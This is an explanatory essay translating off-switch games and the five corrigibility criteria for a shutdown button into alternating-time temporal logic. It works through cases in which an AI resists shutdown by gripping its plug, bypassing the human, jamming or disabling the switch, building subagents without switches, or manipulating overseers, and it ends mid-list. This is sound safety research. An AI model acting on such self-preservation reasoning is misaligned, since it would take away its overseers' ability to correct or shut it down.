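# Translating off-switch games and shutdown formalisms into alternating-time properties

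## Incentives, abilities and the logic used to state them

The shutdown problem is how to build an AI system that people can turn off when they want to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a solution as an agent that people can safely turn off, that tries neither to block nor to force the use of the switch, and that otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. Researchers have proposed several mathematical models of the problem. In the off-switch game, a robot chooses whether to let a human control its off switch. Utility indifference adjusts what an AI maximises so that it gains nothing by influencing whether anyone uses the switch. Safe interruptibility aims to prevent repeated human interruptions from distorting what a system learns. These models come from decision theory and the theory of learning agents, and they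 mostly address whether the AI would want to stop people using the switch.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language from computer science for stating what the participants in a system can bring about. It is suited to asking whether an AI could stop people using its off switch, which is a separate question from whether it has an incentive to. An AI may be able to disable the switch but have no reason to, or have every reason to but no means. No published work seems to translate all three shutdown models into ATL, so a translation has to start from the definitions of the models and of ATL. Throughout, H stands for the human and R for the AI.

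### Reasons to resist shutdown

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing spoke of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". It then describes a disagreement about how hard that would be. Some people had argued that an AI has no reason to resist being turned off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that self-preservation follows from nearly any objective, because a machine that is off achieves nothing. Russell makes the same point with the example of fetching coffee, which a machine can't do if it is "dead".

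Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. The expected utility of a move is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An AI's policy is the rule it actually follows in choosing its moves. Its incentive to make a move is the expected utility of that move minus that of the best alternative, so an AI that maximises expected utility makes the move when the incentive is positive.

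In a toy model of a machine with a plug, H either pulls the plug or leaves it at each step, and R either simply works or works while gripping the plug, which stops pulling from having any effect. R has a one-step job worth 10 if R finishes it and 0 if the power goes first. R assigns probability 0.3 to H pulling, and gripping reduces R's utility by 1. Simply working then has expected utility 0.7 × 10 = 7, and gripping has 10 − 1 = 9, so the incentive to grip is 2. If gripping reduces R's utility by 4 instead, its expected utility is 6 and the incentive is −1, so R leaves the plug alone, although it is just as able to grip it as before.

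Published results on the off-switch game concern whether such an incentive is positive or negative, which depends on what R believes about H. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), for instance, a robot facing a fully rational human never disables its switch, but a robot facing a human of limited rationality leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. These results are useful for robots that reason as assumed, but they give no assurance about a robot that has the same moves and reasons differently.

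*A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes inability from unwillingness with the example of a locked door, which leaves a person unable to enter. According to Wang, a containment mechanism deserves trust precisely because the system inside is unable to get around it. Stating such a claim about R requires a description of R's moves that leaves out R's reasons.

### Game structures and strategies

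Older temporal logics describe how a system will or should evolve over time. ATL adds who can direct that evolution, in the wording of *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025). *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, ties this addition to the difference between closed and open systems. A closed system's behaviour depends only on its own state, while an open system's behaviour also depends on what its environment does. A machine that someone can unplug is open in this sense.

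The description that ATL works on is a game structure. It has the following parts:

- a finite set of states;
- for each player in each state, a list of at least one available move;
- a rule that gives, for each state and each combination of moves, the state that comes next;
- labels that record what is true in each state.

The plug machine has two states, running and off. In the running state each player has two moves, which makes four combinations. If H pulls and R works, the next state is off. The other three combinations lead back to running. In the off state each player's only move is to do nothing, and the machine stays off. The label *off* is true in the off state and false in the running state.

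The list contains no utilities. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, points out that a structure of this sort is strictly a game form, which becomes a game in the economist's sense only when one adds each player's preferences over outcomes. The plug machines with gripping costs of 1 and 4 are therefore the same game structure, although R behaves differently in them.

Standard game structures also assume that every coalition always has a move available, that any move of one player can be combined with any move of another, and that all the players' moves together determine a single next state. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) spells out these three assumptions and drops them. The last two matter for modelling a switch. Because players' choices are independent, R cannot remove H's option to pull the plug in the same step in which H might use it. R can only make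 the pull ineffective or bring about a later state in which H has fewer moves. Because the next state is unique, the modeller can represent a switch that sticks one time in a hundred only by adding chance as a further player or by using a logic with probabilities.

A strategy is a rule that determines a player's move from the whole sequence of states so far. A coalition is a set of players who choose their strategies together. The coalition may be H alone, R alone, both or neither. The outcomes of a coalition's strategies are the infinite sequences of states that can occur when its members follow those strategies and the other players make any moves available to them. Suppose H's strategy is to pull at every step for as long as the machine runs. If R works at the first step, the machine goes off. If R grips for a hundred steps and then lets go, the machine goes off after that. If R grips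 for ever, the machine never reaches the off state. All three runs are outcomes of H's strategy.

### What an ability formula means

Three temporal operators describe a run. X means "in the next state", F means "at some time from now on" and G means "always from now on"; both F and G include the present moment. The ability formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that coalition C has a single joint strategy that makes φ true whatever the other players do. Alur and colleagues explain it as a contest in which, at every step, a protagonist first picks the moves of everyone in C and an antagonist then picks the moves of everyone else. The formula is true when the protagonist can win.

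With ¬ for "not" and ∅ for the empty coalition, these are the formulas one needs first for a switch:

- ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*: "H has a strategy that sooner or later turns R off, whatever R does."
- ⟨⟨R⟩⟩G¬*off*: "R has a strategy that keeps it running for ever, whatever H does."
- ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F *off*: "Sooner or later R is off, whatever anyone does."

The empty coalition has no moves to choose, so it cannot rule out any runs. A formula that begins with ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ is therefore true only if every possible run satisfies the rest of it.

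In the plug machine, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is false because R can grip forever, and ⟨⟨R⟩⟩G¬*off* is true for the same reason. If gripping is removed from R's moves, H can pull the plug and turn the machine off in one step, so even ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X *off* is true, and R can no longer ensure that it keeps running. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F *off* is false both before and after the change, since H may never pull the plug. This is not a defect, because a machine that satisfied ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F *off* would eventually turn off whether or not anyone wanted it to.

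The formula ⟨⟨H,R⟩⟩F *off* is a weaker test that is easy to mistake for the right one. It is true in the version with gripping, because the machine goes off if H pulls and R lets go. When H and R are the only players, it means that some run reaches the off state, which one might check with an older temporal logic. Alur and colleagues call this "collaborative possibility" and contrast it with "adversarial possibility", using the example of a processor that needs access to a memory cell. Requiring that the processor can always get access if all the others cooperate is weaker than requiring that it can get access whatever they do. For a switch, the collaborative version is nearly useless, because an R that can block shutdown will pass it.

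They also work through a railway crossing, with a train and a gate controller as the players. One of their requirements gives the controller the power, at any moment when a train occupies the gate, to have it gone one step later:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(*in gate* → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩X *out of gate*)

The outer part of the formula covers everything that might happen, and the inner part asserts an ability at each moment when the train is in the gate. A player may also be able to prevent an outcome without being able to bring it about. In this model, the controller can keep out a train that has no permission to enter, but it cannot make a train enter, since the train may always stay away.

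Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, observe that functional requirements typically amount to abilities of authorised users, and many security requirements to inabilities of unauthorised ones. *Verification of Multi-Agent Properties in Electronic Voting* (2023) gives an everyday example of both: a passenger should be able to leave an autonomous cab, and an intruder should be unable to take remote control of it. For the off-switch, the corresponding requirements are ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* ("H can force shutdown") and ¬⟨⟨R⟩⟩G¬*off* ("R cannot force its own survival").

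The claim that H can force shutdown is not always equivalent to the claim that R cannot force survival. The first implies the second, since two winning strategies played against each other would produce a run that both reaches the off state and never does. The converse holds when the players take turns, so that only one of them has a choice in any state. In such structures, as Alur and colleagues note, either a coalition can enforce an objective or the remaining players can enforce its opposite. With simultaneous moves, the converse can fail. For example, R might have two sockets and draw power from one while H, at the same moment, cuts one. If they pick the same socket, R shuts down; otherwise it runs forever. Neither player has a winning strategy, because the other has a winning reply to either choice. This is the game of matching pennies, which Wang uses to prove that one side's inability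 to enforce an objective does not give the other side the ability to enforce its opposite. A proof that R cannot force its own survival may therefore leave H without any sure way to turn R off.

### Where the logics came from

Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, traces the ambition to reason formally about ability in artificial intelligence to a 1969 paper in which McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring that a certain strategy will achieve a certain goal. Two logics of the late 1990s gave the idea its present form. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, proposed what is now called coalition logic, which describes what a coalition can guarantee in a single step, and his 2002 paper gave a complete set of axioms for it. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman presented ATL, which covers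 whole runs, at a conference in 1997 and published the full version in 2002. Enqvist and Goranko (2020), in *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*, describe the two logics as independent and different in purpose, since Pauly wanted to formalise the powers of groups, while Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman wanted to specify and verify computer systems. Coalition logic is the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is X, the next-step operator.

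ATL* extends ATL by letting one ability bracket govern a combination of temporal operators. In ATL each temporal operator must directly follow its own bracket, as in ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*, whereas ATL* also allows ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(F *report* ∧ F *off*), which requires a single strategy to secure both a report and a shutdown. Such formulas can require strategies with memory, while for ATL formulas it is enough to consider strategies that depend only on the current state. Jamroga shows why these are not enough for ATL* with a robot that can clean or deliver from the same starting state and has to do both. Without memory, the robot makes the same choice each time it visits that state, so one of the tasks never gets done.

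### Which behaviours count

To compare a shutdown model with an ability formula, one has to decide which behaviours of R to consider and which behaviours of H.

ATL requires H's strategy to work against every behaviour available to R. Enqvist and Goranko call success against any possible behaviour of one's opponents "a somewhat extreme perspective", since real agents mix cooperation with competition. This strictness is part of the appeal for an off switch, because the guarantee does not depend on anyone understanding R's goals. It also means that the plug machine fails the test even when gripping reduces R's payoff by 4 and R, by its own calculation, would never do it. One can instead consider only the rational behaviours, those that R has reason to choose. This rules out gripping in the example, so H can force shutdown. But the result then depends on R's beliefs. If R thought H would pull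 with probability 0.9, simply working would be worth 1 and gripping 6, so gripping would be rational again. A still narrower option is to consider a single policy, such as the one a particular system has after training, but the result may no longer hold if the policy changes.

Adding payoffs to the logic does not settle this choice. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) extends ATL* so that a single strategy must both achieve a temporal goal and guarantee a given long-run average payoff. For example, H may have one strategy that turns a machine off and another that earns a steady income by leaving it on, but no strategy that does both. The guarantee must still hold against every behaviour of the remaining agents, whatever they stand to gain.

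The weakest requirement is that H has some strategy that guarantees shutdown. This is enough to make ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* true, even if H could never find the strategy. In Jamroga's example of robots on a rescue mission, ATL* can express that the robots can rescue everyone in the building, but not that they know how to. A stronger requirement is that H can follow the strategy with the information and means H actually has. The strategy must then at least be uniform, which means it makes the same move in any two situations H cannot tell apart. A third option is to predict what H will do instead of asking what H can do. Suppose H pulls the plug with probability 0.3 at each step, and R simply works at every step. The chance of shutdown within ten steps is then 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F *off* is still false, because a run on which H never pulls the plug remains possible, however improbable.

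*Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) shows that a restriction on the kind of strategy allowed in ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ applies only to the members of C. All other agents may still use strategies with full information and unlimited memory. If an analyst restricts H to strategies it can carry out with partial information and limited memory, R therefore remains unrestricted unless the analyst limits R too. The off-switch game assumes a rational R that predicts H's habits, whereas plain ATL places no such limits on R and requires only that H have some strategy. If the two give different results for the same switch, the assumptions about either player may be the cause.

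## Writing the off-switch game as a game structure

### The game and its payoffs

The off-switch game consists of one decision by R and at most one by H. R is considering some act, such as placing a large order on H's behalf, and it moves first. It can bypass H and act at once, wait by telling H what it proposes and letting H decide, or quit by switching itself off. If R waits, H either presses the off switch or allows the act, and R carries out the act if H allows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count any act that prevents H from switching R off as a bypass, such as disabling the switch.

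Let U be the utility of the act for H, and let the off state have utility 0. The payoffs are then:

| R's move | if H presses | if H allows |
|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | U |
| bypass | U | U |
| quit | 0 | 0 |

These payoffs belong to both players, because R's aim is to maximise H's utility. The difference between the players is in what they know. H knows U but cannot write it down for R, and R has only a probability distribution over its possible values. (In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) H lacks some of R's information, and R then sometimes avoids shutdown even when H is perfectly rational.)

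Waiting is attractive only if H's choice depends on U. In the plug machine, H pulled the plug with probability 0.3 whatever the job was worth. Suppose H is equally indiscriminate here and allows the act half the time, whatever U is. Waiting is then worth half of E[U], the expected value of U. This lies between the value of quitting, 0, and the value of bypassing, E[U], so waiting is never better than both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike, which R can learn nothing from.

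So let π(U) be the probability that H allows an act of utility U. Waiting is worth the average of π(U) × U over R's beliefs, and the incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}.

The second term is the value of the better of bypassing and quitting.

### A rational human's choice as free information

A rational H allows the act when U is at least 0 and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting then replaces every negative value of U with 0 and leaves the positive values as they are. Compared with bypassing, R avoids the losses; compared with quitting, it keeps the gains. The incentive to defer is the smaller of these two advantages:

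Δ = min{Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}.

Neither quantity can be negative, so with a rational H, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If R assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, both quantities are above zero and R strictly prefers to wait. This is Theorem 1 of the off-switch game. It closely parallels a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who maximises it. R learns from H's answer whether U is positive or negative before acting, and waiting for the answer does not itself reduce R's utility.

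For example, R might believe that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4 for some act. Bypassing is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and quitting is worth 0. If R waits, a rational H allows the act only when U is +10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and Δ is 4. The formula with the minimum also gives 4, the smaller of the expected gain of 6 that R would lose by quitting and the expected loss of 4 that it would risk by bypassing.

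If R is certain that U is +10, waiting avoids no losses, so Δ is exactly 0. R then has no reason either to bypass a rational H or to wait, and a small change can break the tie. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* adds a penalty for asking H. With any such penalty, an R that is certain about H's utilities always disables the switch, even though H is rational. An uncertain R can still prefer to wait if the penalty is small enough. In the worked case, a penalty of 1 lowers Δ from 4 to 3, and R still waits. The same paper includes 1,000 simulations in which a robot estimated a human's utilities from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose a move. A robot that kept only its best estimate, with no measure of its uncertainty, never deferred.

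### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a noisily rational H, who is more likely to err when less is at stake:

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)).

The parameter β measures how error-prone R believes H's choices are. H becomes perfectly rational as β approaches 0, and H's choice approaches a coin toss as β grows without limit.

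In the worked case, H chooses correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−10/β)) whether U is +10 or −10, because the stakes are the same size. If R waits, it gains 10 when H allows a good act and loses 10 when H allows a bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 × p − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − p) = 10p − 4, and Δ = 10p − 6.

| β | p | value of waiting | Δ | R's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 | wait |
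| 5 | 0.88 | 4.81 | 2.81 | wait |
| 10 | 0.73 | 3.31 | 1.31 | wait |
| 24.7 | 0.60 | 2 | 0 | wait or bypass |
| 50 | 0.55 | 1.50 | −0.50 | bypass |
| no limit | 0.50 | 1 | −1 | bypass |

R stops deferring once p falls below 0.6, which happens when β exceeds 10/ln 1.5, or about 24.7. This threshold for p equals R's probability that the act is good. More generally, if R gives the act a probability q of being good, and q is at least one half, then Δ = 10(p − q), so R defers as long as it thinks H's judgement is more likely to be right than its own best guess. An R with q = 0.9 stops deferring once β exceeds about 4.6. If q is 0.4, the threshold for β is again about 24.7, but beyond it R quits instead of bypassing.

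Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, reach the value 10p − 4 by a different route. They let Nature move first and choose U, which H observes and R does not. Nature then also decides whether H will choose well or badly. In their analysis R can have any belief about U, and H's errors can follow any pattern, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive their detailed results for a noisy H from a normal distribution. For that distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they find

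Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(H overrides R's best guess).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which H becomes more likely to allow the act as U increases. The first term is what R expects to gain from H's responding to U, and the second is the expected loss if H's interventions had nothing to do with U. Since the first term grows with σ², a designer might secure deference by making R very unsure of itself, but this can lower the expected payoff. Suppose that the act is good with probability 0.9, that β is 10, and that the designer has programmed R to believe the probability is 0.6. R waits, and the true expected payoff is 10 × (0.73 + 0.9 − 1), or about 6.3. A well-calibrated R would have bypassed H, with an expected payoff of 8.

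### States, moves and labels

Two recent papers do related work. *The Oversight Game* (2025) concerns an AI that repeatedly chooses between acting autonomously and asking a human. The off-switch game is a special case in which play reaches a state where the AI has acted or one where it is off, and stays there. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) takes a family of games in which a runner moves through a network while a demon removes links, and recasts them as structures for ATL\*. In the turn-based version, each state is marked with the player whose turn it is, and the other player can only "skip". Turn markers and the "skip" move are also enough for the off-switch game, and the rest follows from the definitions of the game and of ATL.

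The game needs four states. In *start*, R has not yet chosen. In *asked*, R has waited and H has to answer. In *acted*, R has carried out the act. In the fourth state, R is off.

| State | R's moves | H's moves | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | bypass, wait, quit | skip | bypass leads to acted, wait to asked, quit to off |
| asked | skip | press, allow | press leads to off, allow to acted |
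| acted | skip | skip | acted |
| off | skip | skip | off |

The label *off* is true in the last state and false in the other three. The original game ends after one or two moves, but runs in ATL are infinite, so the last two states lead back to themselves.

The loop at *acted* is a modelling decision. The original game ends with the act and leaves open whether H could switch R off afterwards. If H could, then H could force shutdown eventually even after a bypass, and only the act itself would have escaped H's control. The loop represents a bypass that permanently disables the switch. It fits less naturally when H has allowed the act, since the switch presumably still works, but H can force shutdown from *asked* either way, by pressing the switch there.

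The translation leaves out the payoff table, R's distribution over U, the function π and the parameter β. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017), it drops the game's preference relation and keeps its action relation.

Because U is a fact about the world and not only about someone's preferences, one might want to keep it in the game structure. To do so, following Wängberg and colleagues, one adds a state in which Nature chooses between +10 and −10, and a separate copy of the four states for each choice, which makes nine states in all. The two copies have the same moves and the same *off* labels, so any formula about *off* has the same truth value in matching states of the two copies, and four states are enough for such formulas.

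The larger structure is useful for describing H's behaviour. "Press if U is −10, otherwise allow" is a strategy for H in the nine-state structure but not in the four-state one, where no state records U. Neither structure has a strategy that matches the noisy H, because an ATL strategy assigns a definite move to each situation, while the noisy H chooses at random.

### Where the human can force shutdown

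The checking procedure of Alur and colleagues finds the states in which ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is true by working backwards. It starts with a set containing only the off state, then repeatedly adds every state in which H has a move that leads into the set whatever R does, until there are no more states to add.

The state *asked* qualifies, because pressing leads straight to *off* and R can only skip. *Start* does not qualify, because H can only skip there, and if R bypasses, the next state is *acted*, which leads nowhere else. The procedure therefore stops with two states, *off* and *asked*. In *start*, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is false. Only one player at a time has a choice in this structure, so R can ensure its own survival, and ⟨⟨R⟩⟩G¬*off* is true in *start*. Once R has waited, H can turn it off in one step, so even ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X *off* is true.

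All this holds for every β, because β does not appear in the structure. With β = 0, R has an incentive of 4 to wait and will wait, but the formula is false at the start because R could have bypassed H. With β = 50, R prefers to bypass H. If R waited anyway, H could force shutdown, even though R expects H to choose wrongly 45 per cent of the time.

If bypass is removed from R's moves, R can only wait or quit. Both lead into the collection, so *start* joins it. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is then true at *start*, again for every β, and H's winning strategy is to press when asked. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X *off* remains false there, because R may wait and shutdown then takes two steps.

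This depends on R having to leave *start*. If R could also stall, keeping the game in *start*, it could do so forever and never ask H, and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* would be false again even without bypass. An analysis that removes bypass but overlooks R's ability to stall therefore gives the wrong answer.

### Why payoffs and beliefs drop out

As the off-switch game and the plug machines with different gripping costs both illustrate, every ability formula has the same truth value in any two games with the same game structure, however much their payoffs and beliefs differ. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2006), in *On the Logic of Coalitional Games*, list this among the limitations of ATL and similar logics, which have "no direct mechanism" for preferences, and they build a logic with explicit preferences to address it.

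Changing R's goals, then, cannot change what H can force. Suppose that bypassing lowers R's utility by 1, a complication that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention but do not analyse. In the worked case, bypassing is now worth 1 and waiting is worth 10p − 4, which is more than 1 whenever H chooses correctly more than half the time. This penalty is enough to make R defer at every finite β, but ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is still false at the start. It would also be false if the penalty were much larger, or if R were completely unsure about U.

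Changing the available moves can change whether the formula is true. Deleting one of R's moves may make ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* true but can never make it false, because a strategy that works for H against more moves also works against fewer. Deleting one of H's moves may make the formula false but can never make it true. R's incentive to defer, Δ, depends on the available moves as well as on beliefs. Without bypass, R's only alternative to waiting is quitting, and Δ rises from 4 to 6 for a rational H and from −0.5 to 1.5 at β = 50.

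One objection to this independence is that payoffs can be put back into a game structure as labels. In the nine-state version, let the label *no loss* be true in both off states and in the *acted* state where U is +10. R can then guarantee *no loss* for H by quitting. Without knowing U, it has no other way to do so, because if U is −10, bypassing leads to a loss, and so does waiting if H allows the act. An R that cared only about guarantees would therefore quit, whereas the R of the off-switch game waits, with a Δ of 4. The labels bring in the payoffs but not the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and Δ depends on both.

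The other objection is that the line between goals and moves is not fixed. If training has left R with a program that never outputs "bypass", one could say that R does not want to bypass H, or that bypassing is not among its moves. On the second description, training has changed the game structure. The logic does not determine which description is right. If R's moves include everything its hardware and connections permit, an ability formula that is true before retraining will remain true afterwards, but if they include only what its present program would do, the formula may become false.

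### What the game was built to ask

A defender of the incentive approach can reply that ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* should be expected to be false at the start, because the game includes bypass by design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied whether a rational R has an incentive to hold off and let H press the switch, and that question makes sense only if R could do otherwise. Deleting bypass makes the formula true by removing the situation they wanted to study.

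Deleting bypass from a model is also much easier than deleting it from the world. The game is meant to represent situations that may involve deception or physical coercion, and a capable system may have ways around its overseers that nobody has thought to list. The ability formula is false for every such system, whether or not the system would use its opportunity. Δ can distinguish these two cases. It can also distinguish an R that sensibly overrules an incompetent H, as when an autonomous car ignores a toddler's instructions, from one that overrules everybody.

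This reply is right about the purpose of the game, but the answer from Δ is only as reliable as the assumptions about R. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an AI might fail to defer because it doesn't value learning, or because it does but isn't certain to learn people's actual preferences. The first is possible because the result about free information applies to agents that maximise expected utility, and some other decision rules allow an agent to reject free information. R can also be wrong about H. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey on how an agent with a wrong prior about human rationality or values can keep resisting correction. In the worked case, an R that takes β to be 50 when H is perfectly rational will bypass H and forgo 4 units of expected utility.

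R may also have another way to learn about U, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Let β be 10, so that waiting is worth 3.31, and suppose R could disable the switch, run a test that reveals U, and then act only if U is +10. That plan is worth 6, so R has a strong incentive to disable its switch, even though its uncertainty about U and its aim of serving H's interests are unchanged.

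The incentive result also relies on H's ability to switch R off. Theorem 1 assumes that R goes off when it waits and H presses the switch, which in the game structure means that ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X *off* is true in *asked*. Suppose the switch has a fault, so that pressing it leads to *acted*. If R knows about the fault, waiting is worth the same 2 as bypassing, and Δ is 0. If R does not know, it still calculates a Δ of 4 and waits, but the act goes ahead even though H presses the switch.

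## Writing shutdown requirements as formulas

### Five criteria for a shutdown button

A faulty switch violates a requirement that the off-switch game takes for granted, namely that R goes off when H presses the button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, made this the first of five criteria for a system with a shutdown button. In their model, R acts once, H then presses the button or leaves it alone, and R, having seen which, acts once more. The designers have one utility function for R's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function for R to maximise, such that:

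1. R has an incentive to shut down if H presses the button;
2. R has no incentive to prevent H from pressing it;
3. R has no incentive to press it itself or to cause H to press it;
4. R has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too;
5. in all other respects, R maximises its normal utility function.

No ability formula exactly matches any of these criteria, because the criteria concern what R has reason to do, and the formulas describe what can happen or what someone can force. The closest formulas are given below. In them, *press* is true just after someone has pressed the button, and *task* is true once R has done its job.

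| Criterion | Nearest formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obey the button | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(*press* → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F *off*) | every press leads to shutdown, whatever anyone does |
| 2. Do not prevent a press | ¬⟨⟨R⟩⟩G(¬*press* ∧ ¬*off*) | R cannot ensure that it keeps running without a press |
| 3. Do not cause a press | ¬⟨⟨R⟩⟩F *press* | R cannot ensure a press |
| 4. Successors obey too | the formula for criterion 1, with a stricter *off* | every press shuts down R and all its descendants |
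| 5. Otherwise do the job | ⟨⟨H,R⟩⟩F *task* | on some run, R does its job |

### Obeying the button

ATL labels states rather than moves, so the off-switch game needs an extra state, *pressed*, between *asked* and *off*. Only shutdown can follow *pressed*, so the formula for obedience is true at the start. It holds even though R can bypass H, because a run without a press cannot violate it, so obedience alone gives H no power over R.

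In the model of Soares and colleagues, the same formula is false. R chooses its last action after seeing the press, and shutting down is only one of its options. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ covers all the options, including those R would never choose, so a utility function can meet the criterion even though the formula is false. To make the formula true, the designers would have to change the available moves, for instance by installing a button that cuts the power without waiting for R to comply.

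Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a definition of obedience that lies between these two. R is obedient if, under the policy it actually follows, a shutdown request leads to shutdown with probability 1. The definition assumes that H makes the request, so it also covers requests that H would not in fact make. They argue that a behavioural definition like this is easier to test than a claim about incentives, because the tester does not need access to R's internals or have to assume that R maximises utility. However, the definition covers only one policy, which retraining may replace.

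### Preventing and causing a press

The criteria about preventing and causing a press are in tension, because raising *c*, R's payoff for shutting down after a press, makes preventing a press less attractive and causing one more attractive. Suppose R's job is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and R expects H to press with probability 0.3. R can also jam the button or press it itself, either of which lowers its payoff by 1. Doing neither is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3*c*, jamming is worth 9, and pressing is worth *c* − 1.

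| *c* | do neither | jam | press | R's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 9 | 4 | jam |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | do neither |
| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | 11 | press |

Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, R will give up some utility to prevent a press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. They consider the second case potentially very dangerous, because an R that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get people to press it.

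The game structure is the same for all three values of *c*. R can jam the button and can also press it, so the formulas for criteria 2 and 3 are false, even for *c* = 10, where R neither jams nor presses the button. If the designers remove both moves, the formulas become true, even for *c* = 5, where R would jam the button if it could.

Soares and colleagues would object to that last design. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". A system smarter than its designers might get around restrictions that seem solid to them. Even if the designers expect its search for a way out to fail, they have still built a program that would harm them if it succeeded. The ability formula doesn't capture this danger because it covers only the moves listed for R.

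It also does not capture persuasion. In ATL, H keeps all its moves whatever R says, so an R that always talks H out of pressing has not *ensured* that H won't press, and an R that frightens H into pressing has not ensured a press. Carey and Everitt describe another route, in which R makes itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do great harm, so a sensible H leaves it on even though H can still force shutdown. They exclude this case with a separate condition, called caution, which requires that shutting R down not leave H with negative expected utility, where zero is a neutral outcome.

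*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines the two approaches by making an ability part of R's utility function. One term depends on whether the switch works, meaning whether R would go off if it waited and H then told it to shut down. In the off-switch game this is the truth value of ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X *off* in the state *asked*. R loses utility if its action changes the expected value of this indicator. In the single-round version the loss is an absolute difference, so repairing a broken switch would reduce R's utility as much as breaking a working one. Soares and colleagues, by contrast, want R to tend to repair such faults, or at least report them.

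### What counts as off

The criterion about successors requires a stricter label but no new temporal operators. In Carey and Everitt's definition, shutdown covers the AI system and any subagents, so R may obey the command and still fail to shut down, for example because it has built a helper without a switch. The label *off* must be false while any descendant is running. It must also be false if a dormant copy is due to start later, because otherwise play could leave the off states.

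Even for a single machine, the modeller has to decide which states to label "off". Soares and colleagues give the example of a system that has begun to construct a building. If it immediately gives up control of its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby, but if it has to dismantle what it has built, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. Applying the label too early makes the formula easy to satisfy but worthless. Applying it only after an orderly shutdown is safer, but H must then be able to force a whole sequence of steps.

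They also find a tension between keeping successors obedient and maximising the normal utility function, because it is unclear how much time and effort R should spend on keeping them obedient. An R that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The formula avoids this problem only because it is a condition on the whole system and not an instruction to R, so it gives no guidance on how R should make this trade-off.

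### Usefulness

⟨⟨H,R⟩⟩F *task* is a weak requirement, but the list needs it. Without it, a machine that is permanently off would pass every other test. With it, a machine that could do its job but always idles still passes, so most of what "maximise" meant has gone. ATL\* can express more:

⟨⟨R⟩⟩(G¬*press* → F *task*)

This formula means that R has a single strategy that completes the task on every run in which H does not press the switch. In the off-switch game, if the task is the act, R has such a strategy even without bypass. R waits, and H then either presses the switch or allows the act.

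The five formulas are compatible, and even a desk lamp with a working switch satisfies them all. The original criteria are much harder to satisfy together. Nayebi proves that no single reward function meets all five across a class of environments in which R can shut itself off, can overwrite its own rewards with a larger constant, and can reach catastrophic states that its reward function rates as good. Nayebi's own proposal instead uses five separate utility terms, with safety taking priority over the task. The difficulty remains after translation, but as a problem of limiting R's moves rather than finding a suitable utility function. Limiting moves is easy for a lamp. As Soares and colleagues observe, problems arise when a system is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating people or building agents without buttons.

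### Three strengths of human ability

⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* describes H's power at one moment: H can force shutdown if H starts now. Two further formulas describe whether that power lasts:

- ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*: "In every state that play can reach, H can force shutdown."
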